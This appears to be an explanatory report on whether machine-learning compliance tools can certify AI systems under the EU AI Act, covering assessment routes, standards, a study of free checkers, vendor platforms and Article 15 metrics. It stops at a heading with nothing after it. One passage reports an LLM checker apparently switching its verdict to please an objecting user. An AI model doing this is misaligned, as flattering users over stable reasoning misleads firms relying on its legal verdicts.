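# Can Machine-Learning Tools Reliably Certify That Other AI Systems Meet Regulation?

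## What it means to certify an AI system under the EU AI Act

Compliance tools are software products that assess, score or document whether an AI system meets a rule. Companies sell them to businesses that build or use AI. Some use machine learning, often a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can read, write and judge documents. In Europe, the rule is usually the EU AI Act, which has its own procedure for showing that a system complies and specifies who may do what. How far anyone can rely on a tool's verdict of "compliant" depends on where in that procedure the tool is used.

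The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. It bans a short list of practices, imposes transparency duties on some other systems, and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking or biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety part of a product, that needs third-party assessment under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the main deadlines and changed several procedural rules. The amending text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the original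 articles.

A fictional forty-person firm sells software that takes a job description and CVs from an employer and ranks the applicants by predicted fit. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Under the Act, the firm is the provider because it develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the employer is the deployer. Some Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk class if the provider documents its conclusion that they pose no significant risk and registers them. The CV ranker cannot be exempt because it profiles individual people, and the Act always treats Annex III systems that do so as high-risk.

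### What the provider has to show

Conformity assessment is the Act's term for demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). These cover risk management, the quality of training and testing data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting. Articles 8 to 15 mainly concern the product and Article 17 the organisation behind it, and much confusion about certificates comes from mixing up the two.

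In the technical documentation, the provider describes its system and how it meets the requirements. Annex IV requires this file to cover at least the system's purpose and design, the data, the test results, the oversight measures, the risk management and the plan for monitoring after sale. For the CV ranker, the file would have to explain where the training CVs came from, how the firm tested whether the ranking disadvantages women or older applicants, and how a recruiter can override it. Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may give this information in a simplified form that the Commission is to draw up and notified bodies must accept. Both routes to conformity rely on the technical documentation, which is convenient for makers of compliance tools because software can read it.

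### Internal control, the route for the CV ranker

Article 43 divides high-risk AI systems between two procedures. For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which take in critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts, providers must use internal control, the procedure in Annex VI. The European Commission's *Article 43* page is explicit that no notified body takes part. (A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.)

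Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure, which has three steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. Last, it verifies that how it designed and developed the AI system, and how it monitors the system after sale, match the documentation.

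Article 47 requires the provider to draw up a written, machine-readable EU declaration of conformity, sign it physically or electronically, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The declaration identifies the system and states that it meets the Section 2 requirements. Annex V also requires, among other things, a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility, references to any standards it relied on, and the signatory's name and function. Under Article 47(4), by drawing up the declaration, the provider "shall assume responsibility for compliance" with the requirements. The firm then applies the CE marking, digitally if it delivers the software that way, and registers itself and the CV ranker in an EU database.

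Nobody outside the firm has to examine the CV ranker before an employer uses it, and the procedure produces no "AI Act certificate" for the firm to show employers. The firm can, and perhaps should, commission a voluntary audit, but the audit report does not replace the declaration of conformity.

The provider must also repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The firm would need a new assessment if it retrained the CV ranker to also recommend whom to dismiss, but not if the system kept learning after sale within limits that the firm set out in its original file.

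Article 43(6) lets the Commission transfer all or part of the assessment of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to notified bodies. In doing so, it must consider how effective internal control has been at preventing harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Evidence about how well providers' self-checks work, including those run with compliance tools, would be directly relevant to that decision.

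### Assessment by a notified body

Point 1 of Annex III covers biometrics, namely remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A company that sells cameras able to pick a wanted face out of a crowd belongs here. The rule turns on standards. If the provider has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when the standards are late or inadequate), it may choose between internal control and a notified body. It has to go to a notified body in any of these cases:

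- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- the provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist and the provider has not applied them;
- the EU has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the obligation covers the restricted part only.

The provider may choose any notified body, unless the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions. For those systems, a market surveillance authority (the public regulator that oversees products already on sale) takes the notified body's place.

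AI inside regulated products follows the procedure of the product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. A product does not automatically need a notified body because it contains AI. Where the product law lets a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Section 2 requirements. The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of this group into a sectoral regime, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

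The notified-body procedure, described on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, is much more intrusive than internal control. The provider applies with documentation of its quality management system and technical documentation for each AI system it covers. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17. It also examines the technical documentation and, where its task requires it, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's own tests do not satisfy it. If other reasonable means have failed, it can also get access to the trained model and its parameters on a reasoned request.

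If the system conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". If not, it refuses and gives detailed reasons, and if the problem lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may retest the system. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and can be renewed after reassessment. The notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements.

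This is certification in the ordinary sense, in which an outside body with powers of access gives a reasoned decision that it can later withdraw. Under the Act, it applies to only a minority of high-risk uses, which do not include hiring.

The 2026 amendment made the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI supervision, responsible for any third-party assessment that Article 43 requires when the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose AI model and a system built on it. The rule excludes several categories, including AI in Annex I products. The Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays for them.

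### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 10 requires sufficiently representative data, but neither gives a number. EU product law normally fills such gaps with harmonised standards. According to its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations, reviews what they write and, if the review is positive, publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

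Publication gives a harmonised standard a legal effect that ordinary technical standards lack. Under Article 40, the law presumes that a high-risk AI system which conforms to a published harmonised standard meets the matching requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". An authority can rebut this presumption of conformity, but it has the burden of showing that the system falls short. The presumption applies only if the system actually conforms to the standard, so a compliance tool that wrongly reports that the CV ranker conforms does not create a presumption.

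By late 2026 there was one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, the subject of Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the two bodies that wrote the standard, calls it the first harmonised European standard for the purposes of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the other standards were still under development. CEN and CENELEC had missed the original deadline for the whole set, April 2025, and the extended deadline of August 2025.

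The firm behind the CV ranker can now follow a recognised standard for organising its work, but it has none for judging whether the ranker is accurate enough, or fair enough between groups of applicants. It must decide for itself what Articles 9 to 15 demand, and those demands are hard to turn into measurements. Article 40 ties the presumption of conformity to the requirements of Section 2, while Article 17 is in Section 3. CEN-CENELEC nonetheless presents EN 18286 as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17, and authorities will probably treat it that way, although the Act's wording supports this less clearly than the publicity suggests.

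Because no harmonised standard yet covers the Section 2 requirements, a provider of a biometric system such as face-recognition software could not choose its assessment route if it had to comply today, and would need a notified body.

### Dates, and the supply of notified bodies

Providers do not yet have to comply with the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

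| System | Who assesses it before sale | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| CV rankers, credit scoring, exam marking and other uses in Annex III, points 2 to 8 | The provider, by internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, point 1 | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and opts for internal control | 2 December 2027 |
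| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law provides for, with the AI Act's requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's rules apply to a high-risk AI system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, one lawfully sold unit is enough to protect every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. If a firm sells its first CV ranker in 2026 and never changes the design significantly, it may never have to carry out a conformity assessment. Software companies rarely leave a product alone for years, so most will eventually lose this protection, but they have an incentive to call a change minor. Systems intended for use by public authorities lose the protection on 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

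The supply of notified bodies is the other constraint. Member states have been able to designate them under the Act since August 2025. That October, *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported a warning from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the Act. In response, the 2026 amendment introduced a single application for bodies that seek designation under several laws. It also lets existing product-safety bodies assess AI in their own sectors in the interim if they already meet certain conditions on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028.

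It is unclear how many bodies hold that full designation in late 2026. A shortage would affect biometric systems first, because the interim power does not cover them. The Act requires the Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies with their identification numbers and permitted activities, where buyers can check a notified body's number that appears next to a CE marking. A body may assess only the types of system that its designation covers. Annex XIV, which the amendment added, sorts designations by codes for the type of product or biometric use and for the underlying technology, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

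### Four documents that look alike

A buyer comparing two CV rankers might find a row of badges on each website. They can stand for quite different things.

A conformity assessment under the Act checks whether one particular AI system meets the legal requirements that apply to it. Once the rules apply, a provider may not lawfully sell a new high-risk AI system without this assessment.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and risk processes through which a company governs its AI. A private certification body audits the company and certifies it. A company could earn the certificate honestly and still sell a CV ranker that marks down applicants over fifty, because the auditor checks whether the company has a process for finding such problems and follows it. The certificate is useful evidence of good habits, but it brings no presumption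 of conformity with the AI Act, because the EU has not published ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard under the Act.

A test result applies to one version of a system, tested on one set of data by one measure. Suppose the firm runs the CV ranker on 5,000 past applications and finds that it shortlists women at 92 per cent of the rate for men. That figure belongs in the technical documentation, but deciding whether it satisfies Article 10 or Article 15 requires a judgement beyond the test.

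A self-declaration is any statement that a company makes about itself. The term can mislead because it covers both an "AI Act compliant" banner on a website, which has no legal form, and the EU declaration of conformity, which has prescribed contents, a signatory and liability attached. For the CV ranker, the EU declaration is all the law provides. Objecting that a hiring tool is "only self-declared" is therefore an objection to Article 43(2), since the provider has done nothing irregular. A buyer would do better to ask to see the declaration, check who signed it, and ask what that person looked at before signing.

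### Where software fits

Software cannot legally certify an AI system under the Act, because only a person or a public body can hold any of the roles in the procedure. The Act defines a provider as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body. Only designated notified bodies may carry out third-party assessments, and they must have legal personality, competent staff and independence from the provider. The declaration of conformity gives the name and function of the person who signs it.

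In practice, the Annex VI assessment can largely be a formality, because the provider must verify and examine but the annex does not prescribe how. If a firm buys a compliance tool, feeds it the technical documentation, gets a positive result and signs, it has arguably "examined" its file, even though a machine made every substantive judgement. Nothing in the wording of Annex VI clearly forbids this. The firm remains responsible, however, and a market surveillance authority that later inspects the CV ranker need not give the tool's result any weight. The notified-body route leaves less room for this shortcut, because the notified body must give reasons and run its own tests when the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can use software to do this, but it remains responsible for the decision.

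The amended Act provides for automation in a supporting role. Some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and Article 27 now directs the AI Office to develop a questionnaire template for this, "including through an automated tool", to make the form easier to complete. The deployer remains responsible for the assessment.

The question of whether a tool can "reliably certify" can therefore only be about what the tool contributes to a verdict that a person or body gives. The contribution can have roughly three strengths, and reliability means something different for each.

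A machine-learning tool may draft evidence by reading the firm's code, test logs and design notes and filling in the Annex IV file. The tool is reliable if the file matches the system. It typically fails by writing a fluent paragraph about a bias test that nobody ran, an error that someone at the firm with access to the logs can catch.

The tool may instead advise the signatory. It checks the finished file and might report that the firm tested the CV ranker for differences between men and women but not between age groups. The head of product reads the report and decides whether to sign. The tool's reliability then depends on how many real gaps it finds and how many it reports by mistake. Missed gaps do more damage than false alarms, because a signatory who sees a clean report will tend to stop looking.

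The tool may also replace the assessor's judgement, so that nobody competent to disagree reads the file between the tool's verdict and the signature. The rate of false passes (verdicts of "compliant" on systems that are not compliant) then has to be low enough without any other check. Showing this takes evidence about the tool at least as good as the evidence proficiency tests provide about human assessors. In the case of the CV ranker, the tool replaces the judgement of the firm itself, and no second assessor reviews the file later.

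## What compliance tools examine and what they leave out

A competent assessor of the CV ranker would want to read its technical documentation and test logs, and probably try it out. Most of the tools that a small firm finds by searching the web examine none of this. They produce a result from a form that someone at the firm fills in. Other tools take in documents, test results or records from running systems. The table sorts the tools by the evidence they take in, because that evidence limits what their verdicts can mean.

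| Kind of tool | What it takes in | Machine learning | What it would miss in the CV ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The user's own answers | Usually none | Anything the user gets wrong or does not know |
| Conversational assistant | A description in free text | An LLM, sometimes tied to a script | Facts the user does not think to mention |
| Document reviewer | Technical documentation and similar files | Sometimes an LLM | Differences between the file and the system |
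| Technical test | The model's outputs on test data | Not necessarily | How recruiters use the ranking and how the firm manages quality |
| Governance platform | Logs, test results, documents and staff entries, collected continuously | Varies by feature | Systems and records that nobody has connected |

### How the five kinds work

A questionnaire is usually a decision tree written in advance from the text of the Act. The user chooses answers about the system's purpose, sector and users, and each answer determines the next question or the result. In simpler versions, everyone answers the same yes-or-no questions. An employee describing the CV ranker would pick employment as the sector and candidate selection as the purpose, and the result would be "high-risk". This takes no machine learning. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues,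 2026) examined twelve free tools, eight of which were questionnaires that did not rely on AI.

On product websites, "AI compliance" often refers only to the subject of the check, not to the technology that performs it. AiActs' *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool* is a product page for an "AI-Powered" checker whose main report comes from a questionnaire and a "deterministic symbolic core", meaning fixed rules that give the same output for the same answers. The company uses an LLM to add interpretation, which it keeps separate from the main report. With this design, the product's AI does not examine the customer's AI system, but the design is sensible for sorting systems into legal categories because the user can trace the result to a provision and reproduce it.

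Conversational assistants let the user describe a system in ordinary language and ask follow-up questions. One of the twelve tools, EU AI Act Insight, is a custom version of ChatGPT that anyone with an account can open. Another, Whisperly's checker, looks like a chatbot but mostly follows a script, so a chat window is weak evidence that a model is doing the reasoning. Free text suits unusual systems that don't fit preset options, but the user has to know which facts matter. For example, someone who has never read Article 6 may not think to mention that the CV ranker profiles people.

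Document reviewers compare a file with a list of requirements. AI Compliance Verifier, an open-source academic tool, converts the Act into a knowledge graph (a network of linked legal concepts), derives checklists from it and reports which items are missing from a model's documentation. Other reviewers ask an LLM to judge the file, and the benchmark AIReg-Bench measures how well LLMs do this. Either type could detect that the CV ranker's file has no section on human oversight, but neither has evidence outside the file to show that a bias test described there never took place.

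Technical tests run the model and measure what it does, so the evidence does not depend on anyone's description of the model. COMPL-AI, the best-known example for the EU AI Act, links the law's principles to benchmark results for language models. It does not determine whether a system is prohibited or high-risk, because that depends on how the system is used, which benchmarks do not measure.

Governance platforms are subscription products for larger organisations. Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), a buyers' comparison from a market research firm, describes them as software for defining, approving and enforcing AI policies across a company's systems. It covers products from Credo AI, IBM, OneTrust, SAP and others, and lists evidence collection as one of thirteen critical capabilities. Platforms often combine the other four kinds of tool: a questionnaire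 when a team registers a new system, document review, links to test results, and a feed of production logs. Some features are fixed rules and others are LLM agents, so whether a platform "uses AI" depends on the feature.

### What twelve free checkers covered

Tao and colleagues searched Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's custom chatbot store as a developer might when looking for tools to check a system against the Act, and found 45. They excluded tools that were closed to the public, only gave information, had few users or relied on an early draft of the Act. Twelve remained: six branching questionnaires, two fixed ones, two conversational assistants and two technical tools, COMPL-AI and AI Compliance Verifier. The makers include companies, non-profits, academics and the European Commission. One non-profit's checker drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, so a mistake in such a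 tool can reach many firms.

Two annotators then recorded which of 18 articles of the Act each tool dealt with in its questions or results.

| Provision | Tools covering it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 |
| High-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot (Article 50) | 9 |
| General duties of providers (Article 16) | 6 |
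| Risk management, data, technical documentation, instructions for deployers, human oversight (Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14) | 5 each |
| Logging (Article 12); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 4 each |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27); registration (Article 49) | 3 each |

The tools are good at identifying which category a firm is in but do little else. None of the six branching questionnaires covers any of Articles 9 to 15. The firm behind the CV ranker can learn from almost any of them that its product is high-risk, but it could learn that from Annex III in a few minutes. Before signing the declaration of conformity, it needs to know whether it has met Articles 9 to 15.

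The gap exists because different requirements need different evidence. A form can establish in a few questions that a system ranks job applicants, but checking whether the training CVs represent the people who will apply requires examining the data.

The count of four or five overstates coverage, because a tool counted as covering an article if it dealt with it in any way. The two conversational assistants cover all of Articles 9 to 15 because a chatbot can discuss any article a user brings up. Without these assistants, the only tools that deal with most of these requirements are one fixed questionnaire and two technical tools, which take in documentation or model outputs. Neither technical tool covers Article 5 or 6, so neither could take a firm from classification through to the requirements.

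### What the reports contained

For a closer look, Tao and colleagues ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires and collected the 48 resulting reports. Each case belongs to a different branch of the Act:

- emotion recognition at work, which is prohibited;
- CV screening by its provider, which is high-risk;
- a shop's customer-service chatbot, which has transparency duties;
- a company offering a general-purpose AI model to developers;
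- an email spam filter, which carries minimal risk;
- a model used only for research, which is outside the Act.

All eight checkers gave a risk level and a list of obligations, but only four established the user's role in their reports. For a CV ranker this is a serious omission, because a report that confuses provider and deployer could lead the employer to write technical documentation that is the provider's responsibility.

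The researchers also measured how firmly the reports were worded. They calculated the share of sentences in each report that contained at least one of 213 hedge cues, words such as "may" and "likely" that weaken a statement. The average was 65.0%. The TÜV Risk Navigator had the lowest rate, 33.9%, and the checker from the consultancy Statworx had the highest, 91.7%, although its reports average only about three sentences. The European Commission's own checker reached 82.8%. Of the six cases, CV screening produced the least hedging, 49.4%, probably because the Act explicitly names recruitment.

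Scientific texts in two earlier collections had rates between 0.13 and 0.23, but Tao and colleagues warn that these give only a sense of scale. A word count also can't distinguish good caution from bad. "This may be high-risk" is correct when the answer depends on a fact the tool doesn't have. Tao and colleagues criticize reports for seldom separating a missing fact from a qualification in the law itself. A better report would give the current conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how the conclusion depends on it.

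The 0.650 is therefore weak evidence of how often the checkers are wrong, but it does show that they rarely give definite answers. A head of product could not sign a declaration of conformity based on findings qualified with "may" and "likely".

The reports also gave few practical steps. Of 220 sentences containing words such as "must", "should" or "need", 168 did not tell the reader to do anything specific. Most of those stated a duty, for example that the reader must follow the transparency rules in Article 50. If statements of duties count as useful guidance, the share of unhelpful sentences falls from 76 to 15 per cent. Counting them is reasonable for a tool that promises only to classify, but not for one that a firm has bought to get through its conformity assessment.

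### Wrong answers in, and changing answers out

None of the twelve tools explicitly checked whether the user's input was complete or consistent before producing a legal conclusion. In the TÜV Risk Navigator, for example, ticking "real-time biometric identification" in the list of prohibited practices led straight to a "prohibited" result, although the Act's ban is much narrower and concerns police use in public places. To continue, the user of a lawful private system effectively had to tick "none of the practices mentioned", which was inaccurate. The checker from trail ML, a Munich company, avoided the problem by including the legal conditions in the question.

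That error was a false alarm, but the same weakness can produce a false pass. If an employee at the CV firm thinks "profiling" means building advertising profiles and answers no, a questionnaire that offers an exemption on that basis cannot detect the mistake, because its only input is the answer. The employee has made most of the legal judgement before the software processes anything.

LLM-based checkers can also change their answer while the facts stay the same. In one example, Tao and colleagues put the same scenario to EU AI Act Insight with an identical prompt, once using OpenAI's GPT-4o and once using GPT-5. GPT-4o wrongly produced "prohibited", and GPT-5 correctly produced "high-risk". Because the checker's name and purpose were the same both times, a firm that recorded only the tool's name and the verdict could not explain to an authority why the result differed a year later. It would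 also need to record the model version.

In the second example, a checker wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The new answer was correct, and a human adviser should also give way to a good objection, so the case is less damning than it first appears. But Tao and colleagues worry that the checker seemed to change its answer to please the user, without stable legal reasoning. If so, a mistaken user could have persuaded it to abandon a correct verdict just as easily. The researchers could have tested this by objecting to correct verdicts, but they report no such test.

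Both examples prove that these failures happen. With one case of each, they can't show how often.

### How far the study reaches

The paper concludes that current checkers are useful only for early orientation and may create a false sense of compliance. This conclusion seems sound for questionnaires, because a tool that never receives the test logs can't verify the tests. It is less well supported for products that use machine learning. The 48 reports, and therefore the 0.650 hedging rate, come only from questionnaires. One of the two AI-based tools is mostly a script, so most of the evidence on LLM-based checking comes from a custom version of ChatGPT.

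The study also gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell from it how often a checker gives a false pass. Tao and colleagues did not establish the legally correct answer for every output, because that depends on detailed facts and exceptions. They present their findings as describing coverage under the stated scenarios. The two annotators settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often they had agreed.

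The researchers inspected the tools in September 2025, before the 2026 amendment, so some will have changed since, and the paper still gives August 2026 as the date for most of the remaining duties. All twelve tools are free. Tao and colleagues argue that paying seldom improves the checker itself and usually buys a separate service, such as legal advice or a governance platform. That justifies the choice for a study of checkers, but it leaves the paid products untested. The markets for checkers and governance products are also converging. Collibra, a data governance company, has bought trail ML, as Stan reported in *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (2026).

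### What the paid platforms claim and what they show

For the platforms, most of the public evidence comes from the companies that sell them. Three examples give a fair idea of the range.

Credo AI is an American company that sells a governance platform and an LLM agent for it, the Govern AI Assistant (GAIA). The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has an entry on the platform's "Policy Packs", which turn laws and standards into assessment requirements and report templates. The entry refers to "our" Policy Packs, so it is the company's own description, not the OECD's opinion. In it, Credo AI promises "everything a company needs" for technical assessments and reports. On its website, the company advertises "full alignment" with the EU AI Act, including conformity assessments. It also promises compliance ten times faster and a 60 per cent cut in review times.

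The agent has a more modest role. According to *Announcing General Availability of Govern AI Assistant (GAIA)* (Aldana and Stewart, 2026), the user types a description or uploads documents such as a product brief. GAIA then drafts answers to the registration questionnaire, suggests risks from the company's library and proposes controls to reduce those risks. A person can edit, reject or approve each suggestion. If the CV firm uploaded its sales brochure, GAIA would base its draft on the claims in that brochure.

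Credo AI (2025) invited customers to try an early version of GAIA for about ten weeks, partly to validate the accuracy of its recommendations before broad release. The company also planned to track how often users accepted the suggestions, but this does not measure accuracy, because a reviewer who approved every suggestion would produce a perfect acceptance rate even if some were wrong. The May 2026 release announcement includes figures on how overloaded governance teams are, but none on how often GAIA's answers are right.

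Microsoft's Compliance Manager is a much older type of product. Microsoft's *What is Compliance Manager?* describes it as helping customers "automatically assess and manage compliance" across their cloud services, with templates for more than 360 regulations. Microsoft's *Build and manage assessments in Compliance Manager* lists the EU AI Act among four paid templates for AI rules and standards, which address concerns such as monitoring AI interactions and preventing data loss. Those are mostly concerns of a company that uses AI, and a provider that has to show its model treats applicants fairly would need much more.

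The product's main output is a compliance score, and Microsoft's *Understanding your compliance score* explains how it is calculated. The customer earns fixed points for each completed action, and the calculation uses no machine learning. An action that prevents a problem earns 27 points if users can't bypass it and 9 if it depends on people following a policy. Actions that detect or correct problems earn 3 points if they are mandatory and 1 if they are discretionary.

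Suppose an assessment of the CV firm had only three actions: a centrally enforced password rule, a centrally enforced encryption rule, and a quarterly manual check of whether the ranker marks down older applicants. The first two would earn 27 points each. The third would probably count as detective and discretionary and earn 1. If the firm did the first two and never checked for age bias, it would have 54 of 55 points, or 98 per cent. The score measures progress through a list of tasks, weighted for the risks of running an IT department. Microsoft advertises the product with the slogan "Get compliant, stay compliant", but states on the scoring page that its recommendations are not "a guarantee of compliance".

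Modulos, a Swiss company, goes furthest in handing assessment to machine learning. Its *Put recurring governance work on a schedule* describes an agent that reads the evidence attached to each control and returns a readiness score with the gaps it found. Customers can also write a test in plain language, connect it to their data and receive "pass", "fail" or "error". In the sample test, an insurer's AI assistant must not tell customers that a claim is denied before a human has reviewed it. The agent goes through 4,812 conversations, finds 316 in which the assistant recommended denying or reducing a claim, and matches them to the insurer's records. In three cases the customer was told before a human had reviewed the claim, so the test returns "fail".

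A questionnaire could not find this fault, which was in the timing of the reviews. An insurer could truthfully answer that a human reviews every denial, because all 316 were reviewed. But Modulos labels the screens as sample data that illustrate a good result. They are not evidence that the agent would find those three conversations in a real customer's logs, or that it would not miss others.

The platform also lacks the data behind the figures it records. Modulos' *AI governance that runs on a schedule* states that customers' models and training data stay where they are, which is good for confidentiality. The same page has sample code that sends the platform a fairness value of 0.92 from the customer's own software. If the CV firm sent in its figure of 92 per cent for women's shortlisting rate relative to men's, the platform would store it, date it and link it to a control. It would not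 hold the 5,000 applications used to calculate the figure, so an error in the firm's calculation would go into the record.

### The defence that the tools only help

Vendors can reasonably respond to much of this by saying they never meant the software to decide. Aldana (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of AI*, writes that the answer "isn't to automate decisions" but to automate the work before them: documentation, finding risks and matching controls to them. At Modulos, a document becomes evidence only when a person creates the record, and the control's owner sets its status. Amazon Web Services is more cautious still. It says its Audit Manager collects evidence but "doesn't assess your compliance itself" and does not replace lawyers or compliance experts. Six of the eight questionnaires in the Tao study also came with a disclaimer.

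The defence is consistent with the law, since a person has to sign the declaration whatever software the firm used. It is also good advice, because a person who starts from a competent draft may well do a better job than one who starts from a blank form.

Finding risks is a large part of assessing a system, so software that does this work can influence the decision even when a person makes it. If the software lists eight risks for a CV ranker and omits age bias, the reviewer sees eight plausible risks and has no particular reason to look for a ninth. The software could also make people more thorough by raising a risk that a busy team would have forgotten, as Credo AI claims its agents do. Which effect is larger depends on the tool's error rate and on how much attention the reviewers have left.

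The companies' own sales case suggests that reviewers' attention is scarce. Aldana and Stewart quote a director whose team had approved six of more than 100 requests to use AI. If GAIA lets the same team deal with all of them, each request will get much less human thought than the six did, unless nearly all the time saved was spent typing. A tool designed to draft evidence may then in practice be making the judgement, even though the software hasn't changed. The release announcement doesn't report how often reviewers correct the suggestions or how many errors they miss, which would show whether this happens.

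Modulos has one partial safeguard. When a test fails, the platform automatically reopens the control and notifies its owner, but a person decides when to mark a control as done. A false alarm therefore takes some of the owner's time, while a wrong "pass" triggers no notice and leaves the control closed.

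## Turning a legal requirement into something a tool can measure

A tool that returns "pass" or "fail" needs something to measure and a number to compare the result with. The AI Act gives neither for most of its requirements on high-risk AI systems, so someone has to choose both before the tool runs. If they choose badly, the tool can work as designed and still return a wrong verdict.

This is a problem of validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. Suppose the firm has correctly calculated that the CV ranker shortlists women at 92 per cent of the rate for men. If the firm concludes that the ranker treats women fairly, it is also assuming that the men and women in the sample were equally qualified, that future applicants will resemble past ones, and that the law defines fairness as equal shortlisting rates. Any of these assumptions could be false without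 changing the 92 per cent. Testing the tool on cases with known answers doesn't solve this problem, because somebody first has to decide the right answer to each case.

### Article 15, from the text to a verdict

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The provider must also state the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for the deployer. The firm therefore has to report a figure for the CV ranker, but the Act does not specify which figure or how high it should be. To judge whether the ranker complies, the firm has to choose a property, a test, a metric and a threshold.

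Before a tool can measure whether a system is accurate, someone has to decide what "accurate" means for that system. A CV ranker could be accurate about which applicants recruiters shortlisted in the past, who did the job well a year later, or whom a panel of experts would pick from the same CVs. If the firm chooses past shortlists, a ranker that reproduces the old recruiters' prejudices will score highly. What employers may select for is a legal and political question, but in practice a data scientist often settles it by using past shortlists, because the company already has that data.

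The test is mostly a technical choice. The firm needs applications that it did not use in training, with enough people from each group and jobs similar to those its customers will fill.

The choice of metric can greatly change the result. Suppose the firm tests the ranker on 5,000 applications, and a panel of recruiters considers 500 of the applicants suitable. The ranker shortlists 500 people, of whom 400 are suitable. It has sorted 4,800 applicants correctly, so the firm can truthfully declare an accuracy of 96 per cent. A ranker that rejected everybody would score 90 per cent. The ranker finds 80 per cent of the suitable people, a figure that matters more to the applicants. Now suppose that 50 of the suitable applicants are over fifty and the ranker finds only 20 of them. The accuracy is still 96 per cent, but a suitable applicant over fifty has a 40 per cent chance of being shortlisted,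 against 84 per cent for a younger one. With only 50 people in the older group, a statistician can estimate that its true figure could plausibly lie between about 28 and 54 per cent, and can calculate how many more CVs would narrow the range.

Statistics alone cannot determine whether finding 80 per cent of suitable applicants is enough. The firm could get different answers by comparing the ranker with the best rival product, since Article 8 refers to the state of the art, or with a recruiter working alone. Each suitable person the ranker misses loses a chance at a job, and how many such losses to accept is a political decision, even if nobody at the firm thinks of it that way.

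Robustness and cybersecurity need the same four choices. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into concrete checks and labels each one a test (an empirical measurement) or a control (a safeguard in the design or the organisation). It lists seven checks for Article 15, five of which are tests, including deliberate attacks on the system and the injection of faults. None of the seven has a threshold, and several only establish whether the provider tested something at all. In the calibration check, the assessor reviews whether a model's stated confidence and how often it is right are "appropriately aligned", but the Act does not define "appropriate".

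### COMPL-AI and its missing pass mark

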